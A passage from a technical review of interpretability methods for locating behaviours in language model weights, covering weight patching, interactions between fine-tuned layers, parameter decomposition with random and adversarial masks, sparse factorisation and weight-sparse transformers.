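If the instruction model scores 0.03 at a neuron and the code model scores 0.01, the merged neuron gets 75% of the instruction model's change and 25% of the code model's. Negative scores count as zero. If no model has a positive score, the merged neuron gets an equal share of each model's change.

They compared the merged models with those from six other merging methods on six benchmarks. Their method had the best average in three of the four combinations. IFEval was one of the benchmarks, however, and the advantage disappears without it:

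| Models merged | Score-guided merge | Best other method | Score-guided merge, without IFEval | Best other method, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

Better instruction following is still a useful result, and it is the behaviour Sun and colleagues had studied. But one of the gains is hard to explain as preserving the instruction model's ability, because the merge of the code and instruction models scored 54.0 on IFEval, while the instruction model alone scored 35.5. Simple averaging of the two models also beat the instruction model, with a score of 40.3.

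Sun and colleagues also did not test a merge guided by activation-patching scores, or one with the weight-patching scores shuffled among components. The gain might therefore come from mixing the models unevenly rather than from identifying the components where the behaviour originates.

### When two changes work only together

Swapping one component at a time can miss changes that depend on each other. In the earlier example of a source and a relay, training changed only the source's weight. Suppose instead that it changes both. The source again multiplies an input of 1 by w, and the relay multiplies the result by g:

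output = g × w

If both weights rise from 0.5 to 1, the output rises from 0.25 to 1, a gap of 0.75. Copying only the tuned w gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which recovers 0.25 / 0.75, or one third of the gap. Copying only g does the same. Copying both recovers the whole gap, so one third of it comes only from making the two changes together.

Suppose the output is the product of two weights, w and g, and both rise from 0 in the base model to 1. Copying only one of them into the base model leaves the other at 0, so the output stays at 0 unless both are copied together. The gradient estimate also fails, because the gradient for w is g and the gradient for g is w, and both are 0 in the base model.

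| Intervention on the base model | Recovery if both weights go from 0.5 to 1 | Recovery if both go from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy w | 1/3 | 0 |
| Copy g | 1/3 | 0 |
| Copy both weights | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient estimate for w or g | 1/3 | 0 |
| Copy the source's activation | 1/3 | 0 |
| Copy the relay's activation | 1 | 1 |

In this network, the estimates equal the exact single-swap results in both cases. A more accurate estimate would not help, because neither the estimates nor the single swaps measure the combined effect of the changes. Activation patching still gives the relay the maximum score, as in the earlier example.

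Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this kind of interaction in real models. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and ran all four combinations of early and late layers from the base and tuned versions. The test used the first token on which the two models disagreed. The score was the logit of the tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice, and:

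interaction = effect of the tuned late layers after tuned early layers − their effect after base early layers

In the example where both weights start at 0.5, replacing g adds 0.5 to the output when w is tuned but only 0.25 when w has its base value. The difference of 0.25 is the interaction, and it equals the missing third of the gap.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights, the tuned late layers raised the score by 2.44 logits after tuned early layers, but by only 0.76 after base early layers. This increase was larger after tuned early layers in every pair, including the Llama-3.1-8B pair that Sun and colleagues also studied.

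Not all fine-tuning produces this dependence. Zhou also tested OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers worked about equally well with either model's early layers, adding 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's and 3.28 when they followed their own.

To find out what creates the dependence, Zhou fine-tuned models to give the same answers to two kinds of request. One kind asked for a format such as JSON or XML in ordinary language, and the other used an invented code such as "::DAX::". The interaction was larger after training on the codes than after training on the ordinary requests, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers can already recognise a request in ordinary language but not a new code.

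Zhou swapped large blocks of layers, so these results do not show which heads or neurons depend on each other. But they raise a doubt about the middle-layer heads. If copying a head's weights into the base model recovers little, the head may only be passing on a signal, or training may have changed it to read a signal that only the tuned early neurons produce. Copying the heads into a base model that already has those neurons would help to separate the two cases. If the heads then add more than they do alone, their own weight changes contribute to the behaviour.

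### How well the source and relay labels hold up

The measure favours the tuned model's way of solving the task, because v is a direction in that model's activations. A component scores well if it moves the base model towards the tuned model's state, so a component that made the base model write in capitals in a different way would score nothing. The KL divergence check has a similar limit, since it also compares the patched model with the tuned one. The restoration tests are stronger here because they measure whether the model follows the instruction.

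With this yardstick, the other IFEval tasks gave directions too weak for reliable analysis, so Sun and colleagues left them out. The findings therefore apply to instructions that a single direction at a single layer can represent well. Instructions that the model represents in several places might show a different pattern.

Leaving out W_K and W_V may make heads look less important than they are. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested how much of a tuned behaviour they could transfer through the keys and values that a model stores for tokens it has already read. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks and let each base model generate text using its tuned version's stored keys and values.

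Conventions such as replying in German generally transferred well. Writing only in lower case still appeared in about 48% of answers in the model where it transferred least. Abilities such as extracting records in JSON generally did not transfer. The IFEval tasks are closer to the conventions, so the stored keys and values may well carry much of the behaviour in those tasks too.

The important changes may still lie outside W_K and W_V, because the stored keys and values also depend on every tuned weight in the layers before them, including those of the early neurons. The result is consistent with early neurons changing how the model represents the instruction and later heads reading it. Weight patching could test W_K and W_V directly in Llama-2-13B, where each head has its own, but Sun and colleagues left them out there too.

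The comparison between heads and neurons is also complicated by the number of weights copied. In Llama-3.2-3B, weight patching copies 786,432 weights for each head and 9,216 for each neuron, but the model has 672 heads and 229,376 neurons. Copying 5% of the heads therefore moves about 27 million weights, while copying 5% of the neurons moves about 106 million. Neurons might restore more partly because the test copies about four times as many weights. Sun and colleagues compared their chosen components with random ones, which shows that the choice of neurons matters but does not correct for the difference in weights copied between neurons and heads.

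*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) copied weight changes from MedGemma, a medical model, into the general model it was trained from. Copying the changes to all the MLP blocks recovered 0.70 of the gain on medical questions, but copying random sets of changes with the same number of weights recovered 0.81 on average.

In a second pair of models, the figures were 1.02 for the MLP changes and 1.12 for the random sets. The MLP blocks looked important largely because they contain most of the weights. The study tested whole families of components, so it does not refute findings about particular neurons, but it shows why heads and neurons also need to be compared with sets of weights of the same size.

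Sun and colleagues describe the late neurons as carrying out an instruction that earlier components have recognised. But copying only the tuned late neurons into the base model restored much of the behaviour. If a source is a component whose own weights can restore the behaviour, the late neurons are sources too.

The base model's early layers may already provide a weak signal, which the tuned late neurons amplify. Alternatively, the late neurons may push the model towards capital letters whatever the prompt says. Accuracy on prompts that ask for capitals cannot distinguish these explanations, because a model that always wrote in capitals would also score well. Running the patched model on prompts without the instruction would show whether the neurons respond to it.

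Ablating the early neurons damages the behaviour and copying them restores much of it, which is stronger evidence for their role than a high score alone. The evidence that the middle-layer heads are only relays is weaker. Swapping components one at a time, leaving out the key and value weights, and comparing components of unequal size could each hide a contribution from the heads' own weights.

Weight patching, like grafting, describes only the difference between two models. The base models could already write in capitals when Sun and colleagues added v to the stream, but the scores do not reflect the weights behind that ability. The method also needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour, and no such version is available for most of what a model learns in its original training.

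## Splitting one model's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition writes a trained model's weights as a sum of simpler parts and adjusts those parts until the model needs only a few of them on any one input. The parts the model needs for a behaviour are that behaviour's location. Unlike grafting and weight patching, parameter decomposition needs only one trained model, and it does not rely on units the researcher has chosen beforehand, such as heads and neurons.

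### Why heads and neurons may be the wrong units

Heads and neurons are parts of a model's design, and training does not necessarily put exactly one computation in each. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. This fact may depend on weights in many neurons across several layers. They argue that it would still correspond to a single direction in parameter space, where each weight is one coordinate. Moving the weights along that direction would change the outputs that rely on the fact without changing the others.

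They also trained a small network in which neurons are clearly the wrong unit of analysis. It has 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and for each input x it has to output x + max(0, x). If each neuron handled only one input, half of the inputs would have no neuron. Instead, the function for each input is spread over several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions, which researchers call superposition. Ablating one neuron therefore damages several functions.

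A useful decomposition has to meet four requirements:

- The parts sum to the model's weights.
- The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Ablating the other parts on that input, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

If the parts did not have to sum to the model's weights, they could form a different network that happens to give the same outputs. The simplicity requirement keeps the whole model from counting as one part. Braun and colleagues included every requirement on this list except the test of combinations, which later versions added.

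### From attributions to random masks

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, splits a network into parts that each have their own value for every weight. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output and keeps the k parts with the highest estimates. It then runs the network on the sum of those parts alone and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. Another penalty pushes the full set of parts to sum to the network's weights, and a third limits how many layers and directions each part spans.

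The method found the expected parts in three toy networks, with small errors, but it was hard to use on larger ones. A hundred parts need a hundred times the network's memory. The researcher also has to choose k without knowing how many parts an input uses, and the gradient estimates can be wrong for the same reasons as in attribution patching.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems in June 2025. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each consists of two vectors, V and U, and turns an input x into:

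output of the subcomponent = (V · x) × U

The subcomponent reads the direction V and writes the direction U. A 768 by 3,072 matrix holds about 2.4 million weights, but one of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers to describe.

They also dropped the gradient estimates and the fixed k. Small networks are trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much ablating it would change the output on the current input. At each training step, the method scales every subcomponent down by a random amount, with a smaller maximum reduction for more important ones, and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty keeps the importance values low, so a subcomponent gets a high value only if the output depends on it.

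In a toy network that compresses five features into two numbers, the method could use up to 20 subcomponents but used five, which matched the five columns of the weight matrix. On average, these subcomponents were 0.993 times the length of the matching columns, compared with about 0.9 for the attribution-based method.

In the network with 100 functions, the stochastic method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 subcomponents that were all active together, so they amount to one large part. The attribution-based method had found a separate part for each function in both matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute its result for the second matrix to a badly chosen k. They did not know the right answer for that matrix in advance, so their correction rests on the stochastic method's closer match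 to the network's behaviour. A poor choice of k can therefore produce a neat split that is probably false.

### The adversarial method, step by step

Random masks worked on toy networks but left serious flaws in decompositions of language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added masks that do as much damage as possible. Their method first splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents and a remainder, Δ:

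W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exactly equal to the original weights. Training treats Δ as unneeded on every input, so the subcomponents must reproduce the model's behaviour without it. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations in superposition.

A second network learns alongside the subcomponents to predict g, the causal importance of each subcomponent at each token. It is a transformer that reads the activations entering all the decomposed matrices. Calculated from its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with it.

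The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be on, off or anywhere in between. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The model runs with the masked weights, and the KL divergence measures how much its predictions differ from the original model's.

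Random masks use a randomly drawn value for each r. For adversarial masks, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the r values to increase the KL divergence. During training, the optimiser carries its r values over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per training step. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues restart it on each batch and use the same r values for every text in the batch.

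Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under adversarial masks |
| Importance | g^p, summed over all subcomponents and averaged over tokens |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that the model needs on many tokens |
| Remainder | The average squared size of the entries in Δ |

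The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty when p is 2, but 0.40 when p is 0.4. As p falls, the penalty therefore comes closer to counting the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

The frequency term separates unrelated computations that happen to fit into one subcomponent. If s is the total of g^p for a subcomponent over a batch, the term is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent that the model fully needs on eight tokens contributes 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4. Two subcomponents that are each fully needed on four tokens contribute 18.6 in total, so splitting the eight-token subcomponent lowers the loss if the two halves can work separately.

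### Why every combination needs testing

Suppose on one input, part A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would classify A and B as unneeded. But removing only B raises the score by 3, so a researcher who later ablated B to change some other behaviour would also change this score. Testing different combinations of removals reveals that A and B cancel each other out, and the method then has to mark both as needed.

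Random masks would detect this pair easily, because they change the score by 1 on average, but they are much less sensitive to many small effects. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, in which one part adds 0.03 to the score and the other subtracts 0.03. A typical random mask changes the score by about 0.12, because most of the changes offset each other. An adversarial mask can keep every positive part and remove every negative one, which changes the score by 3.

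The requirement also excludes decompositions that only memorise. A researcher could create one part for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and mark it as needed only there. One extra part could make all the parts sum to the model's weights. Each text would then need only one part, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the model works. This scheme fails the requirement because masks that leave on parts belonging to other texts change the output.

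A related problem affects transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate an MLP block using a few active features at a time. A transcoder with more features available tends to split a general feature into several narrow ones. But when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to their own method from half to four times the usual number, it still used 6,500 to 7,000.

### A small language model in 9,972 parts

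Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them at each token position, or 2.1% of the live ones.

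They measured the model's loss on ordinary text with different sets of subcomponents, all without Δ. They also noted how much of its original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without masks | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
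| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Its loss looks close to the fully trained model's because training lowers the loss quickly at first and then slowly. The selected parts therefore capture much of what the model does, but miss a good deal of what it learned later.

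#### One computation across several heads

The decomposition gives a different picture of attention from one based on heads. Many language models, including this one, have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, it is in the second layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the behaviour comes mainly from one subcomponent of the query matrix, needed on 96.7% of tokens, and one of the key matrix, needed on 99.8%. Both are strongest in the previous token head but also have substantial weights in other heads.

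A subcomponent can by construction span all the heads in a layer, so finding its weights in several heads is only weak evidence that those heads share a computation. Ablation gives stronger evidence. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends strongly to them, while removing any other had no visible effect. Ablating the previous token head alone would remove only part of this computation, and would also remove others, such as one that attends to earlier punctuation and line breaks.

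#### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once by switching off all the others.

The simpler search found six subcomponents. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns. On their own, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But when adversarial masks bring back some of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005.

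The adversarial search found 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are enough to produce the answer but leave out most of the computation, including parts that suppress other continuations. They suspect that most circuits found with ordinary learned masks have the same fault.

Adversarial masks can create mixtures of parts that the model never uses, so a collapse under attack is not conclusive by itself. A second example avoids this problem. After "< u , v", the full model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents from the second layer lowers it to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the same group from a circuit for this prediction, with everything else switched off, and the probability stayed close to 1. Testing the circuit in isolation therefore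 missed parts that matter in the intact model.

Like ablation, decomposition marks a part as needed whether it produces information or only relays it, but how often the model needs the part is a clue to which it does. In the "princess" example, the query and key subcomponents that direct attention are needed on almost every token, as one would expect of a general relay. The value subcomponent that carries the gender information is needed on fewer tokens, though it may still only pass on what an earlier MLP block produced.

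#### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders and compared this with their own decomposition. For the same number of active parts, the decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did. However, transcoders normally learn to match the activations in each layer, while the decomposition learns to match the model's final output.

When the transcoders were also trained to match the final output, the decomposition lost its advantage. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 under the conditions they were trained for, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition. But transcoders trained on clean activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the errors of the ones before it. The decomposition performed about equally well in both conditions. This suggests that the transcoders were partly fitted to one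 set-up, whereas the subcomponents stayed closer to the original blocks.

#### An edit by hand

If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write direction to raise the score of the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

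The manual edit worked, but Bushnaq and colleagues got better results overall with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit for the same success rate, both near emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The comparison slightly understates the value of the decomposition, because they used the subcomponent's importance values to choose LoRA's training examples. On the other hand, they say that they cherry-picked the task because the model has several subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

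### How strong an attack should a decomposition survive?

The decomposition fails when the optimiser has more steps to search for damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model therefore gave the tokens favoured by the original model much less probability than a uniform guess would, although the masks had changed only parts that the method classified as wholly or partly unneeded.

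Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition should survive every attack. In a model with superposition, unused parts still add a little noise to each computation. If 500 of them each add 0.01 to a score and another 500 each subtract 0.01, the noise cancels in the original model, but a mask that removes only the negative parts raises the score by 5. Marking all 1,000 parts as needed would prevent this, but it would make the decomposition almost useless.

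This is the same arithmetic as the cancelling pairs, so it is impossible to tell from a single input whether an attack has found a real flaw or exploited noise. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same r values across a batch, since noise should vary from text to text while a flaw in the decomposition should not. The figures above come from such a test on 128 texts of 512 tokens, so the collapse at 160 steps is unlikely to come from noise in any one text.

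They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest basing it on the ablations researchers are likely to make. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove the parts needed for biology and expect other answers to stay the same. It may not matter if a set of masks that nobody would choose causes problems, or if an edit fails on only a few inputs.

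That standard suits an editor who knows which parts to remove. It is harder to apply when combining explanations of many predictions into an account of the whole model, because no one knows the relevant combinations in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, but they expect that better methods could make it much more robust.

### Decomposing only the part of interest

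Splitting a whole model takes a lot of compute, and many questions concern only one behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version that splits only what the model uses on chosen inputs.

The usual method does not work well on those inputs alone. They produce only some of the model's possible activations, so the subcomponents can take any values in directions that those activations don't cover. The subcomponents may reproduce the chosen outputs, but ablating them may still damage the model's behaviour on other inputs.

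Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of text, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. It also turns the remainder Δ into a catch-all component for everything outside the target:

masked W = sum of (mask × UVᵀ) + mask_Δ × Δ

On the chosen inputs, adversarial masks can remove any amount of Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on. The penalty on importance applies to both kinds of input, which pushes anything not needed for the chosen inputs into Δ. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs of the network with 100 functions, the method found exactly the three matching parts in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for all 100.

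#### A model that handles only CSS

For a larger test, they used the same 67-million-weight model and targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The decomposition took about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other kind of text they tested, and on English it mostly predicted "the".

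The 1,638 subcomponents are nearly sufficient for CSS, but the model also uses many of them for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore could not erase the model's ability to write CSS by removing them all. They searched for subcomponents that the model often needed for CSS but rarely for other text, and found some with narrow roles. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such a subcomponent made the model worse at CSS and left its predictions for other languages unchanged.

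#### Erasing and swapping two abbreviations

Python programmers usually load two popular libraries with the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" in a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embeddings. They found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and some for both.

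Removing the subcomponents specific to one abbreviation stopped the model from producing it, and the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When the decomposition used neither ordinary text nor a catch-all, its subcomponents reproduced the two answers equally well, but removing them badly disrupted other predictions.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then tried to make the model swap its abbreviations for numpy and pandas. They picked one pair of subcomponents in an attention value matrix and another in an MLP output matrix, each with one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They swapped the write directions within each pair and adjusted their lengths, but left the read directions unchanged. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in real code. Most other predictions hardly changed, even where the original model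 predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

The swap is a stricter test than erasure, because many kinds of damage can remove an answer but few can produce the other one. The training had not optimised for the swap, and Vigouroux and Sharkey report that these were the only two pairs they tried. They suggest that the model stores the two associations in the specific subcomponents. However, the attention pair copies information from the library's name to the last token, so it may only relay information stored elsewhere. Swapping the outputs of a relay with separate channels for numpy and pandas would also exchange the answers.

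### Whether the parts are the same each time

If decomposition finds real parts of a model, repeating it from a different random start should find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run and measured their similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Ordinary transcoders that imitate one layer agreed better across runs, at 0.81, but transcoders trained on the final output scored only 0.44.

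Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Attention depends only on how queries match keys, so both can rotate together without changing the result. A computation that spans several directions can also be divided into rank-one matrices in more than one way. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into one part for each number, or into one part for their sum and one for their difference.

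In such cases, only the group of subcomponents has a meaningful location. But Bushnaq and colleagues found a similarity of just 0.32 when they compared whole groups across runs. They doubt that a model has a single correct decomposition and give more weight to how well the parts hold up under ablation. A claim that a behaviour depends on a particular subcomponent should therefore come with evidence from several runs.

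Vigouroux and Sharkey report strong agreement between two runs on the numpy and pandas prompts in the four-layer model, especially for read directions. The choice of target also affects which subcomponents appear. They found 77 subcomponents for these prompts, while the full decomposition needed 1,708 for the same inputs. Subcomponents that are always active together on a narrow target can merge, so each targeted subcomponent may combine several that would separate on broader text.

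### Duplicates that the tests cannot see

Testing every combination reveals parts that cancel each other, but not parts that duplicate each other. Suppose either part A or part B is enough for the model to recall a fact. If the method marks A as needed and B as unneeded, ablating B by any amount leaves the answer unchanged, because A always stays on. The decomposition passes the test and has a lower importance penalty than one that marks both as needed. But if a developer removes A to erase the fact, B still supplies it. Such backups are one possible cause of self-repair.

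The danger is greater in targeted decomposition, where the duplicate is hidden in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey check for this by removing a subcomponent both from the full model and from a model made only of the selected parts. If removing it does harm only in the smaller model, something outside the selection was probably compensating for its loss in the full model.

They tried the check on a toy network that had learned the same copying task in two attention layers. The decomposition had left many of the duplicates in the catch-all. The check also found signs of missing duplicates in the CSS decomposition, but none for numpy and pandas in the 12-layer model. The erasure experiment supports the numpy and pandas result, because any backup would have remained active in the full model. The check works only when a duplicate compensates almost completely, so it can assess only a small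 fraction of subcomponents.

### Sparse factors for larger models

The language models in these experiments have at most 12 layers, and a full decomposition requires training an importance network larger than the model itself. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a much cheaper alternative in August 2026. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

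W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. Like a subcomponent, the unit reads one direction and writes another, but it connects to only a few of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A solver borrowed from model compression finds A and B by minimising the average of |hW − hAB|², where h is an activation entering the matrix, within a limit on the number of non-zero entries. It needs no masks or importance network. A variant fits the weights without any sample text.

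On one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, the method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also used it on one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. In both models, reproducing or disrupting a behaviour took fewer connections with their units than with the alternatives. Exact factorisations without zeros needed more connections, so the gain comes from the sparsity. Part of that gain is built into the measure, which counts connections.

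The comparison with adversarial decomposition is incomplete. The original version did not reproduce the model accurately enough in these experiments, so Yan and colleagues excluded it from the circuit tests and used a variant that learns to match the matrix's own output. Their units also meet a weaker standard. Yan and colleagues rank the units with gradients for each task, then use mean ablation to remove either the top units or all the others. They test only one set at a time, so two units that cancel each other out could both look unimportant.

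Errors add up as the method replaces more of the model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero entries reduced it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained with sparse weights from the start (3.45). But this further training rewarded accurate predictions of text, not agreement with the original GPT-2, so the retrained units may carry out a behaviour differently from the weights they replaced.

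## Models trained with most weights set to zero

Researchers can also train a model so that its behaviours are easier to locate. In an ordinary, dense model, almost every neuron connects to every channel (single coordinate) of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most of those connections have a weight of exactly zero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot spread one concept over hundreds of channels, so each behaviour should end up in fewer places.

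### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they learned to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix is allowed two nonzero weights and its entries are 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, the last two become zero. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one can become nonzero again if an update makes its magnitude larger than that of a kept weight.

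Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the number of weights allowed to be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each node, a much milder restriction.

One part stays dense, a table of token pairs that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights do not have to store common pairs.

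### Pruning to the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single and a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could make the choice.

The units of circuits in these models are very small. A node is one neuron, one channel of a head's query, key or value, or one residual channel that a block reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

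The search trains a mask over the nodes, with a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The mask switches each node on or off for all prompts and tokens, and a node that is off takes its average value over the training text. The target task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

Gao and colleagues test whether a circuit is sufficient by mean-ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. They test whether it is necessary by ablating only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. The necessity test is more informative because the search already selects circuits for sufficiency.

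At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Part of that gap comes from measuring circuit size by edges, because ten channels and ten neurons have 100 edges between them in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one.

Drori (2026), in the replication *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, measured circuit size by counting nodes and also found smaller circuits in sparse models, though less consistently. The models had two layers and were trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two did, and the reduction was smaller.

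### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The first MLP block uses two neurons to turn the opening mark into two signals. Channel 985 detects a mark of either kind, and channel 460 records which kind it is. If d is 1 at an opening double mark, s is 1 at an opening single mark and both are otherwise 0, the signals are roughly:

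channel 985 = d + s

channel 460 = d − s

(The trained weights are not exactly 1 and −1.) A head in layer 10 then reads both channels. One weight connects channel 985 to the head's key, so the opening mark has a large key and other tokens do not. The query is a positive constant, which makes the head attend to the token with the largest key. Another weight connects channel 460 to the head's value, so the head copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

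Suppose the string so far has 20 tokens, and the attention score is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, gives that mark e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or about 89%, of the attention. The head's output is 0.89 if the mark is double and −0.89 if it is single. A last weight writes this output to channel 83, where a positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value favours a closing single mark.

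The head's output on channel 83 follows the same pattern outside the task. Across the whole training set, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this channel as an especially clean example, whereas some other nodes respond to several things.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. With so few edges, a researcher might be able to find the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task. Other circuits have more connections. In the circuit that closes nested lists, the main channels have 283 edges, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

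One head in the nested-list circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete, unpruned model closes long nested lists with one bracket instead of two.

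### What sparsity costs

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Longer training improves predictions but generally makes circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference arises because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion outside them.

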